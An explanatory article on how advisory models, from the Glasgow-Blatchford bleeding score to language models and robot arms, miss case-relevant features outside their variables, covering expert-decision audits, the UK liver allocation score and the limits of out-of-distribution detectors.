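# Teaching Advisory AI to Notice When a Case Falls Outside the Variables It Reasons Over

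## What it means for a case to fall outside a model's variables

An advisory model gives a person an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Some are as simple as a card on which a doctor adds up points to find a level of risk. Others are large language models, which take a description in ordinary prose and answer in prose. All of them work from a limited set of considerations. When a case depends on something outside that set, the model can still return an answer, often a confident one, but that answer is for a simpler case than the one the person asked about.

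The following case is constructed, but every part of it is ordinary. A woman comes to an emergency room after vomiting a little blood. The doctor works out her Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of how dangerous such bleeding is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) lists its nine inputs as urea and haemoglobin in the blood, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black tarry stools, fainting and sex. The score is a whole number from 0 to 23 and rises with the risk that the patient will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. This woman's haemoglobin is slightly low, which adds one point, and everything else is normal, so she scores 1. *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Orpen-Palmer and Stanley, 2023) reports that most guidelines consider patients who score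 0 or 1 safe to send home, and the score misses very few people who turn out to need treatment. Her score therefore supports sending her home.

She also takes blood thinners (anticoagulants), which raise the risk of severe bleeding, and is the only carer of a disabled son, who is at home and cannot stay alone overnight. The nine inputs cover neither fact.

The blood thinners and the son are missing from the score in different ways. The blood thinners are an omitted predictor. If someone added a tenth box for them and collected enough outcomes, patients with that box ticked would presumably do worse, and the box would receive a weight. The son makes no difference to whether an ulcer bleeds again, so a statistician who added him to the formula would find a weight of about zero and rightly remove him. He still matters to the decision, because a night in hospital would burden this family in a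 way it would not burden most patients, and a collapse at home would leave two people in trouble with nobody to call for help. His situation is a *morally relevant feature*, a fact that counts for or against an action whether or not it helps to predict an outcome.

The son could help predict an early departure, though he matters for a different reason. The review *Why Do Patients Leave against Medical Advice?* describes a 2019 hospital study in which 18.2% of the patients who walked out did so because of domestic problems, a category that includes caring for dependent children or a spouse. A model of early departure might therefore include him as a risk factor.

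The difference matters to anyone who builds such a tool. Outcome data can in principle expose a missing predictor, but no amount of data about bleeding will reveal that the son is relevant, because the data don't measure how a decision burdens the people it affects. Alur and colleagues, whose work concerns predictors, acknowledge that they do not address goals other than accuracy, such as fairness.

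The two facts also support different decisions, since the blood thinners are a reason to admit her and the son is, at first sight, a reason to discharge her. The best answer may be to admit her and find someone to stay with him tonight, but a score that sorts patients into "admit" and "discharge" cannot give that answer. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that statistical prediction requires a small set of possible outcomes as well as machine-readable data. An unusual case may call for an answer missing from that set, as well as depend on facts missing from the data.

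### Schemas, written and unwritten

A model's *schema* is the set of variables or considerations it reasons over. An *omitted feature* is a fact that affects the right answer but that the schema doesn't cover. An *out-of-schema case* is one whose right answer depends on an omitted feature.

Whether a case falls outside a model's variables depends on the schema. *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding* (Mohammadyari, Aflak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortened version of the Glasgow-Blatchford score that keeps pulse, blood pressure, urea and haemoglobin and drops the items that require more interpretation. Fainting is one of the dropped items, so the same fainting patient can be an ordinary case for the original score and an out-of-schema case for the short one. Neither version includes age, although several rival scores do, and the paper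 reports that clinicians worry about sending elderly patients home even when the score is 0.

Whether a case falls outside a model's variables also depends on the question. If the woman scored 12, she would stay in hospital whether or not she took blood thinners. They would no longer affect the decision to admit her, though they would still matter a great deal to her treatment.

Every schema leaves out nearly everything about a person, so every case could be said to fall outside its variables. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Recht quotes, came close to that position in 1942. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home therefore has an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that this one either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered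 arguments of this type by saying that if each patient really is unique, the clinician is as helpless as the statistician, because clinicians also choose treatments by what they have seen happen to other patients. Hill seems right, at least for anyone who has to give advice. A fact counts as an omitted feature only if it bears on the answer, so the colour of the woman's coat doesn't count.

A risk score's schema is printed on the form, but a language model's schema is usually implicit. It may come from a rubric that developers used to grade the model's answers during training, or from a prompt template with headings for history, vital signs and test results. It may also be just a habit of reasoning, in which the model responds to a question about a bleeding patient by considering pulse, haemoglobin and the risk score because texts about bleeding patients tend to cover them.

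This makes the problem odder for a language model than for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The score has no field for the son, but anyone can mention him in a prompt. The model may even repeat that information correctly in its summary of the case, and he may still have no effect on the recommendation. A fact can therefore be in the input but outside the schema. The schema may also shift with the wording of the request, so that a model that weighs a carer's duties when asked about discharge planning leaves them out when asked about triage. An implicit schema therefore has to mean the considerations a model habitually weighs in *a given kind of case*, and nobody can establish it by reading a specification.

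### Four situations that need different remedies

People use "the model has not seen this before" to describe at least four different problems, which are worth separating because a fix for one does little for the others.

The mildest form is an *out-of-range value*, where a field is filled in but its value is unlike those in the data behind the model. Suppose the woman's pulse were 190. The Glasgow-Blatchford score treats pulse as binary, so 190 adds the same single point as 105. A model that took pulse as a continuous number would be extrapolating from patients unlike her. Software can flag values outside the training data's range, and a person can then check whether the reading is a typing error or an emergency.

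A *blank field* is different again. The box for haemoglobin is empty because nobody has sent her blood to the laboratory. The form shows what is missing, so the remedy is to do the test or ask the question. The main danger is that software will fill the gap with an average value and treat it as a measurement.

Another kind is the *fact without a field*, which the schema has no place for even though evidence of it exists, either in text the model receives or in somebody's knowledge. The blood thinners and the son are both examples. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) uses the machine-learning term "unobservables" for features that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model, and stresses that people often have access to some of them. A worker on a child-maltreatment hotline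 hears what the caller says and how, while the risk model has only administrative records. A doctor at the bedside can notice a change in a patient's emotional state that the monitoring data do not capture. Sometimes the missing information is already structured but stored elsewhere, as when a model predicts recovery from coma using only brain-wave recordings while the patient's other test results are on file.

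Clinicians routinely ask about facts of this kind. In *Evaluation and treatment of gastrointestinal bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants* (Singer, Abraham and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel sponsored by the American College of Emergency Physicians says doctors should ask about anticoagulants when taking a medication history, including the strength and the time of the last dose. The panel endorses using the Glasgow-Blatchford score for discharge decisions, alongside the patient's clinical state and other findings. When the score is used as intended, the clinician's conversation with the patient therefore covers some of what the score omits. An advisory model that also takes over the conversation has to ask about the omitted facts itself.

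Users will not reliably supply the missing information unprompted. Holstein and colleagues cite field research in which people were often unsure which information the model had and which only they had. A doctor who assumes the software has already accounted for a patient's blood thinners has no reason to mention them.

The person does not always have more information than the model. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that a formula and a clinician may have identical information, partly overlapping information or nothing in common, or one may have everything the other has and more. In most of the studies they knew of, the clinician had everything the formula had, and often more. They found none in which the clinician had strictly less. When a language model has a long medical record in its prompt, its information probably overlaps only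 partly with the doctor's. It may have a line from an old clinic letter that the doctor never opened, but lack what the patient said in the corridor.

The last situation is the *fact without a trace*, which nobody knows and nothing records. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee whose future depends on which old friends he happens to meet in his first few days out of jail. They also mention genetic dispositions that science could not assess when they wrote but might one day. In the woman's case, the fact might be an inherited clotting disorder she has never had reason to suspect.

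No method can detect a fact of this kind in a single case. Alur and colleagues write the outcome as Y = f(X, U) plus noise, where X is the recorded inputs and U is information outside them. Suppose two patients have the same X, but only one has the clotting disorder. Any warning the model computes is a function of X, so it is the same for both. A better detector will not help if the disorder has left no mark in X or in anything else the model can obtain. The remaining options apply to whole populations, such as collecting new kinds of data or stating plainly how often patients with similar records do badly.

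When only the patient knows a fact, however, a model that reads only the health record can't use it any more than if it were unavailable everywhere. Alur and colleagues observe that the record may not mention blood thinners at all, for instance if the patient has had little contact with the health system. One question to the patient would settle whether they take them. This is the strongest argument for models that can ask questions, since asking is the only way to find out whether the patient can supply the missing fact.

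### The broken leg

The best-known example of an omitted variable comes from Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who in 1954 gathered the evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives a 90% probability that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the table will still give 90% because it has no variable for broken legs.

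A person who sets the table's figure aside here makes an *override*, replacing the tool's output with their own judgement in one case. An *exception* is a procedure set in advance for cases the tool does not fit, such as a rule that the table doesn't apply to anyone in plaster. Meehl accepted that clinicians may be able to spot such cases, but he insisted on tracking how accurate their guesses were, because once a clinician has made one "we can check up on him actuarially".

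Adding a variable for broken legs would be a poor fix, because other rare events, such as funerals and floods, can also keep a man at home on a Friday, and nobody could list them all beforehand. Meehl's reader recognises that the broken leg matters on learning of it, which requires general knowledge about legs and cinemas but no data about Glotz.

The broken-leg example makes noticing look easier than it is in harder cases. The leg is in plain view, and its effect is nearly certain and undisputed. The woman's blood thinners lack most of these advantages. They raise her risk, but the doctor may be unable to say by how much, and her low score suggests the risk is small, so it is unclear how much the advice should change. The son fits the example even less well. The broken leg makes the prediction wrong, and better information would correct it, but with the son the prediction about bleeding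 may be exactly right and the advice still bad.

### Calibration, unusual inputs and withheld answers

Machine-learning researchers have several tools for deciding when to distrust a model, and their names recur throughout the literature.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across a group. If a model is calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the bad outcome. As Recht explains, a statistical rule treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, and its score is an average over all of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 patients share the woman's nine values and 100 of them take blood thinners. Of those 100, 8% go on to need treatment, against 1% of the other 900. That makes 8 + 9 = 17 patients, so a tool that gives all 1,000 a risk of 1.7% is perfectly calibrated for this group. But the woman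 takes blood thinners, as she could tell anyone who asked, so 8% is the better figure for her. In notation, the tool estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome given the recorded inputs, and her doctor wants E[Y | X, U].

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* methods score how much an input differs from the training data. They are well suited to detecting the out-of-range value. A detector that uses only the nine inputs has no basis for flagging the woman's case, because all nine of her values are common.

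In *selective prediction*, the model answers only when an estimate of its reliability passes a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it removes the answers most likely to be wrong only if the reliability estimate is good.

*Abstention* is any response that withholds a definite answer, including a referral to a specialist or a clarifying question such as whether the patient takes anything that affects clotting. A *flag* is a statement by the model that the case may fall outside its schema, and it names the feature concerned. A model can flag a case and still answer, for example by reporting that the score supports discharge but doesn't include blood thinners. It can also abstain without a flag, in which case the doctor knows that something is wrong but doesn't know which feature is responsible.

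A language model may also detect that information is missing and then answer as though it were complete. The *detection-to-abstention gap* is the difference between how often a model detects missing information and how often it then withholds its answer. In the emergency room, for example, a model might correctly write that the time of the last anticoagulant dose is unknown, then recommend discharge in the same note.

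## Finding out which relevant features the model leaves out

The people who build a model can find many of its omissions before it advises anyone. The cheapest way is to write a scope statement, a single page that gives the model's inputs, the outcome it predicts, the time horizon, the population it suits and the considerations its builders know they have left out. For the Glasgow-Blatchford score, drawing on the description that Alur and colleagues give, the page might read:

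| Entry | Glasgow-Blatchford score |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Urea, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black tarry stools, fainting, sex |
| Outcome | Transfusion, a procedure to stop the bleeding, or death |
| Horizon | 30 days |
| Population | Patients with acute bleeding from the upper gut; later work also validated the score for the lower gut |
| Left out | Blood thinners, age, the patient's duties at home |

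The last row should give each missing feature's name and the reason it is missing. Blood thinners belong there as a missing predictor and duties at home as a morally relevant feature, but other facts are absent because somebody decided they should not count. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) notes that Georgia State University keeps race and ethnicity out of its early-warning systems for students. Without the reasons, a model that treated every absent fact as a gap to fill would start asking students about their race.

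When a language model's schema is implicit, its builders can list the considerations that come up in its answers to real cases of one kind. That list will be too long, since it includes facts the model mentions but does not weigh. The builders can find out which facts affect the model's answer by changing one at a time and rerunning the case.

### When the outcome leaves something out

An omission in the outcome row of a scope statement can be just as large as one among the inputs, where readers tend to look for gaps. The UK's system for allocating donated livers is a well-documented example. Since March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, has ranked most adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score combines 21 facts about the patient, including age, with 7 about the donor.

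Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. Each produces a curve showing the patient's chance of still being alive at each later date. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves over five years:

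benefit = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Here S₁(t) is the chance of being alive after t years with this liver, and S₀(t) is the chance without a transplant. The area under a survival curve up to year five is the average time a patient lives within those five years. Survival after year five is not counted, so a patient who would live 40 years after the operation gets no more credit than one who would die just after the fifth anniversary.

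In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 33 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. The transplant gives the younger patient 30 extra years and the older patient 12. But suppose that within the five-year window, both average 4.5 years with a transplant, while without one the younger averages 2.5 years and the older 1. The younger patient then scores 2 and the older 3.5, so the older patient is offered the liver.

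*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, traces the five-year limit to the data: the developers had only five years of follow-up. It also quotes a patient group that objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group pointed out that the limit underestimates the years a younger patient stands to gain. It added that long waits damage younger people's prospects of a career and a family, and that they have not yet had the chance to live their lives. Longer follow-up would address the complaint about lost years but not the one about careers and families, which concerns a morally relevant feature that survival curves don't measure.

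There is still a case for the score. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports NHS Blood and Transplant's response that someone has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the system saves more lives than the arrangement it replaced, and suspect this is because it measures urgency better or because livers now go to the neediest patients nationally. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver is about 4.5 of those five years. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without one.

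That serves the aim of reducing deaths on the waiting list better than the aim of gaining more years of life from each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* sets out both aims. BBC News found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The gap could have several causes, but a five-year limit would be expected to make younger patients wait longer.

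The score was still in use when NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, was written. The review lists two changes to the calculation since the launch: in October 2022 the survival models received new estimates, and in May 2023 the calculation stopped including whether the patient was in hospital.

Comparing the aim ("years of life gained") with the outcome ("years of life gained, up to five") reveals the mismatch, as does running the model on two patients who differ only in age. Checking the inputs for a missing age field would not reveal it, because age is there. Narayanan and colleagues recount how a 31-year-old patient, Sarah Meredith, discovered the bias by using a web calculator that a surgeon's team had built. Testing the model on made-up patients also exposes faults that are hard to see in a formula. The first version of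 the score predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. This was not obvious from the coefficients because the two groups had separate models.

### Testing whether experts use something the inputs lack

A scope statement only lists omissions that somebody has thought of. Alur and colleagues' statistical audit, ExpertTest, can use experts' past decisions to give evidence of omissions that nobody has identified.

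The audit tests the null hypothesis Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where X is the model's inputs, Y is the outcome, and Ŷ is the expert's decision. The hypothesis is that among patients with the same inputs, the expert's decision gives no further information about the outcome. It holds if doctors use only the inputs, or if any other facts they use are unrelated to the outcome. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
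2. Compute the loss for the experts' real decisions, for instance the share of patients they admitted needlessly or sent home wrongly.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two decisions. Compute the loss again, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random. That share is, in effect, the p-value, and a small one is evidence against the hypothesis.

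If the doctor had no relevant information beyond the inputs, it was arbitrary which patient in a pair got which decision, and swapping the decisions should help about as often as it hurts. Suppose two patients have the same nine values. The doctor admitted one, who then needed an urgent procedure, and sent home the other, who stayed well. Swapping those decisions would turn two correct calls into two errors. Only pairs that differ in both decision and outcome are informative, because in any other pair a swap leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged.

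The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They first compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules for admitting everyone above a given Glasgow-Blatchford score. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who would be admitted under the rule, and specificity is the share of patients without one who would be sent home.

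| Decision rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Accuracy is a poor way to compare the doctors with the rules, because it counts an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed bleed as equally bad. The doctors are less accurate than every rule except the most cautious one, but the most accurate rule sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome.

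The study's definition of that outcome also makes cautious doctors look worse. It includes only an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It omits transfusion, which is part of what the score was designed to predict, so a patient who needed only a transfusion counts as one who could have gone home.

The swaps led to a different conclusion about the doctors. When the researchers formed 1,808 pairs, the largest number possible, 66 swaps would have raised the loss and 4 would have lowered it. By chance alone, those 70 informative pairs would have split roughly evenly. In that run 265 pairs were not exact matches, so a doctor might have been reacting to the small differences in recorded values. But with 1,000 pairs, all identical on all nine inputs, the split was still 42 to 2 (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs it was 5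 to 1 (p = 0.061), so a hospital with few patients could easily miss a real effect.

Doctors can be less accurate than a score and still have information it lacks. Alur and colleagues explain this with a small model in which the outcome is X + U plus noise. The algorithm is given only X, while the expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative. Without the noise, a patient with X = 10 and U = 1 has an outcome of 11, and a patient with X = 10 and U = −1 has an outcome of 9. The algorithm predicts 10 for both and is off by 1 each time. The expert adds the signs and predicts 1 + 1 = 2 for the first patient and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. These estimates are much less accurate, but they put the two patients in the right order, which the algorithm cannot do. More training on X would not change this. Similarly, a more sophisticated model trained on the nine Glasgow-Blatchford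 inputs could not fully capture the information the doctors were using.

In this study, admission might affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. A patient in a hospital bed is easier to operate on than one at home, and if admission made procedures more likely, the doctors would look more perceptive than they were. The researchers reply that a gastrointestinal specialist, typically not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, and that they also counted discharged patients who came back, but this only reduces the problem.

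The test also needs inputs that can be matched, so free-text cases can't be paired directly. Alur and colleagues mention a variant that uses an algorithm's own prediction as X, which seems the natural choice for a language model. An auditor would pair cases that the model rated equally risky and check whether the experts' decisions still separated good outcomes from bad. A positive result could mean that the experts used a fact outside the model's schema, which the model either never received or received and gave no weight.

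A positive result does not identify the missing feature. The doctors may have been asking about blood thinners, or they may equally have noticed that some patients looked ill. The test also cannot find a fact that experts ignore. If nobody in the emergency room asks about blood thinners, the doctors' decisions will not reflect which patients take them.

The test would miss the disabled son from the earlier example even if every doctor took him into account. If doctors sent carers home more readily than other patients with the same nine values, swapping the decisions would raise the loss about as often as it lowered it, because caring for someone doesn't change the risk of bleeding. The doctors' consideration for carers would then look like noise, and an auditor who trusted the result might recommend removing that discretion.

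### From a test result to a named feature

Schechtman and colleagues got closer to naming the missing features by combining an adapted ExpertTest with the experts' own notes. Their data come from a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University. Five specially trained advisors worked with 520 students, using software that predicted academic risk. After each meeting, the advisors recorded which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling, and could add a written comment. The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

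Advising differs from prediction because the advisor is trying to change the outcome. The researchers therefore replaced the doctor's decision with the advisor's action, and tested whether it was associated with a term grade average of at least 3.5 or with enrolment the following term. They paired similar students and swapped the actions within each pair. They also ran each test in reverse, because an advisor may notice and help a struggling student whose grades are still low at the end of term.

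Five interventions were significantly associated with grades or enrolment after correction for multiple testing. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with enrolment. Asking the student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress towards the degree were each associated with lower grades. The adjusted p-values were between 0.040 and 0.050, so none of these results is strong by itself. Actions in the first year showed no significant association with outcomes at four years.

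The five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the analysis, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm lacked. That estimate seems high because it counts every intervention of a significant type, including schedule recommendations, which advisors made to most students by default.

The paper also proves that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone can never establish this kind of expertise. To count as expertly targeted, an action has to improve the outcome, respond to a fact the algorithm lacks, and work better because of that fact. A causal process that meets these conditions can generate exactly the same data as one that doesn't. In the case of the schedule recommendations, students who ask for help with next term's courses already intend to come back, so the advice would be correlated with enrolment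 even if it were useless.

The pairing allows another explanation for the results. The researchers did not have the software's risk scores, and they matched students on their characteristics at enrolment and, for the term-by-term tests, on the term. Two students treated as near-identical could therefore have had very different grades the term before. An advisor who warned the weaker one about progress may have relied only on the university's records, which an algorithm could also read.

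The comments are more convincing on this point because they give reasons. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult and needed classes close together. Another had no permanent home, and a third missed an appointment while sorting out a refund that had gone to the wrong bank. The counts are just as useful to someone building a model. Of 166 reasons that advisors gave for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, mostly missed or unbooked appointments. Low engagement is common enough and easy enough to record that it could be an input. Personal circumstances came up only five times and, like the broken leg, are too varied for each to have its own field.

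### Corrections that no weighting explains

Written reasons are not always available, and outcomes can take years to arrive. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) look for signs of a missing feature using only people's corrections to a robot.

Their robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. It compares possible paths on three features: how efficient the movement is, how close the cup stays to the table and how far it stays from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the weighted sum is the path's cost, C. Such robots usually learn by assuming that the person has some set of weights in mind and finding the set that best fits the person's movements, but this method picks a best set even when every set fits badly.

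The researchers add a confidence parameter, β, to the robot's model of the person. The probability of a human movement is proportional to exp(−βC), so cheap movements are likelier than costly ones and β controls how much likelier. At β = 0 the person might as well be moving at random, as far as the three features go, while a very large β describes someone who follows them almost perfectly. The robot estimates β together with the weights. If one set of weights explains the movement well, that set gets a high probability and a high β. If the most probable β falls below a chosen threshold under every possible set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. (Doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so the method fixes the overall size of the weights to make β comparable between them.)

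In one simulated demonstration, the cup stays low over the table, and the robot correctly puts most of the weight on closeness to the table, with the highest available β. When a real person demonstrates the same motion less steadily, the robot still finds the right weights but with a somewhat lower β. A third demonstration keeps the cup away from the person's body, which is not one of the three features. The robot's belief spreads across all the weights at the lowest values of β.

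When a person pushes the arm while it is moving, the robot compares their effort with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it tracks. Someone who pushes mostly sideways, and happens to bring the cup a little nearer the table, has used far more effort than that change required. The estimated β is then low, and the robot barely changes its weights. Without this check, a robot whose user was trying to keep the cup upright treated the pushes as evidence about the table and moved back and forth erratically.

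With this method, the robot can detect that a feature is probably missing but not which one, so the signal is not enough to serve as a flag. A low β can also occur because the person is clumsy or inconsistent. The experiments covered only simple movement tasks with a few features.

Doctors' overrides could serve the same purpose for an advisory model. If a doctor admits one of two patients with the same nine values and sends the other home, no weighting of the nine inputs explains both decisions. The doctor may know something relevant or may just be inconsistent, and ExpertTest would use the patients' outcomes to tell which. The robot's method can't make this distinction because it doesn't use outcomes, but for the same reason it can detect the influence of a factor like the woman's son. If doctors regularly decided differently for carers, the nine inputs would explain their decisions less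 well. A prejudice against some group of patients would have the same effect, so somebody still has to ask the doctors why they decided as they did.

Bobu and colleagues also point out that the more features a system can draw on, the easier it is to find some combination that fits any single correction, and the more corrections it takes before no combination fits them all. This problem is likely to be worse for language models than for robot arms. One demonstration may reveal a gap in a model with three features, but a language model can find a plausible reason for almost any one decision, so its builders would need many varied corrections of the same kind of case before a missing consideration stood out.

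## What detectors of unusual inputs can and cannot catch

Once a model is in use, something has to identify the individual patients affected by its omissions, which a list of known omissions cannot do. The simplest option is software that scores how unusual each input is. These detectors are good at catching bad data and unfamiliar equipment. They are much worse at catching cases where an omitted feature matters, and they cannot catch those cases at all when the patient's recorded values are all ordinary.

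### Range checks and four scores

The simplest checks need no machine learning. A range check compares each value with limits taken from the training data or from physiology, and a missing-value check stops the calculation when a field such as haemoglobin is empty. Unlike the more elaborate scores, both checks show which field has the problem.

A learned model can miss errors that a range check would catch. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested 24 detectors on intensive-care patients' records. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unusual input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In one test, they multiplied a single value in each record by 10, 100 or 1,000. On one of the two databases, a detector that relied on the confidence of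 a simple neural network scored 0.41, 0.27 and 0.14 respectively, as the network became more confident with more extreme values.

Range checks look at one field at a time, whereas the scores that researchers have developed take in the whole input. Most of them start from a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer produces one number for each class, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities that add up to 1:

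p(class c) = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_i)

*Maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value counts as a warning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made it the standard starting point. The method is good at finding inputs that fall between known classes, such as a patient whose readings point equally to a good and a bad outcome.

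Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and −5, although the network responded much more weakly to the second input. The *energy score* keeps that information:

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_i / T)

With the constant T set to 1, the negative energies of those two inputs are about 12 and 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real example from a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its maximum softmax probability was 1.0 for a photograph of the familiar kind and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. They then set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, the energy score wrongly accepted 33% on average, compared with 51% for softmax.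 The energy score suits inputs that are far from anything in the training data but that the network still classifies with confidence.

The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) sets out the method. For each class c, the builder computes the average feature vector μ_c, along with a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The distance of a new input with features e(x) from that class is

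(e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

and the input counts as unusual if even the nearest class is far away. Because of Σ, the score can pick up odd combinations of ordinary values. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg would each pass a range check, but few people have both.

*Density models* learn how common each kind of input is, p(x), without using classes. They can miss unusual inputs even though they are meant to describe everything recorded, not only what helps to separate the classes. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that several kinds of density model trained on photographs of common objects gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't rely on likelihood. It uses a network that reversibly turns the training data into random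 noise with a known bell-shaped distribution, then tests whether the noise from a new input looks like a draw from that distribution.

Detectors generally catch unusual inputs more easily the further those inputs lie from the training data, although scores based on a classifier's confidence can get worse instead. In the intensive-care tests, the best detectors distinguished patients in one hospital database from patients in another almost perfectly. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues treated patients over 70 as familiar and younger patients from the same database as unfamiliar, the best AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A detector is therefore worth adding to an advisory tool to catch lab results reported in different units or a move to a very different hospital. It may also give warning as the tool ages, since a model's performance can drop sharply on medical data collected only a couple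 of years later, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021).

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Better scoring formulas may not much improve detectors built on classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's confidence measures how clearly an input fits one known class better than the others, and that feature distance measures how atypical the input's features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

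In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur and legs alone, and nothing in its training rewards it for learning how cats differ from dogs, so it had discarded that difference even though the pixels contained it. Something similar happens when a user mentions a disabled son in a prompt and the language model's recommendation takes no account of him.

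To find out how much information the features had lost, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a second classifier, called an oracle, to separate ImageNet photographs from other images using only the networks' features. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both kinds, which a real detector never has, but still could not cleanly separate the harder images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. However, the oracle was linear, and a more flexible one might have reduced the error somewhat.

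Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because there was no way to tell in advance which features mattered. When the researchers picked the most informative feature directions in hindsight, detection using the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

The usual remedies don't solve this problem. One is to train an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Their disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the networks would all agree, but they could still be shown a dog, which fits none of those categories.

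Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds unfamiliar images to the training data and rewards the network for being unsure about them. This helped with most of the unfamiliar classes Li and colleagues tried, but it also made the network over 10% less accurate on altered versions of the images it was supposed to recognise. Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", the network rejected bottles and cans but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice.

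Detection improves slowly as models get larger. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was trained on images from across the internet, but its oracle still had more than 5% error on the hardest set, and the best practical detector did much worse.

They are sceptical of density models too. Suppose half the training pictures are dogs of 1,000 breeds and half are cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate any dog as about 100 times more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help someone trying to detect pictures that show neither animal. Which inputs count as unusual depends on the distinctions the user cares about, and the density p(x) doesn't include those distinctions.

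### Replies and results from 2026

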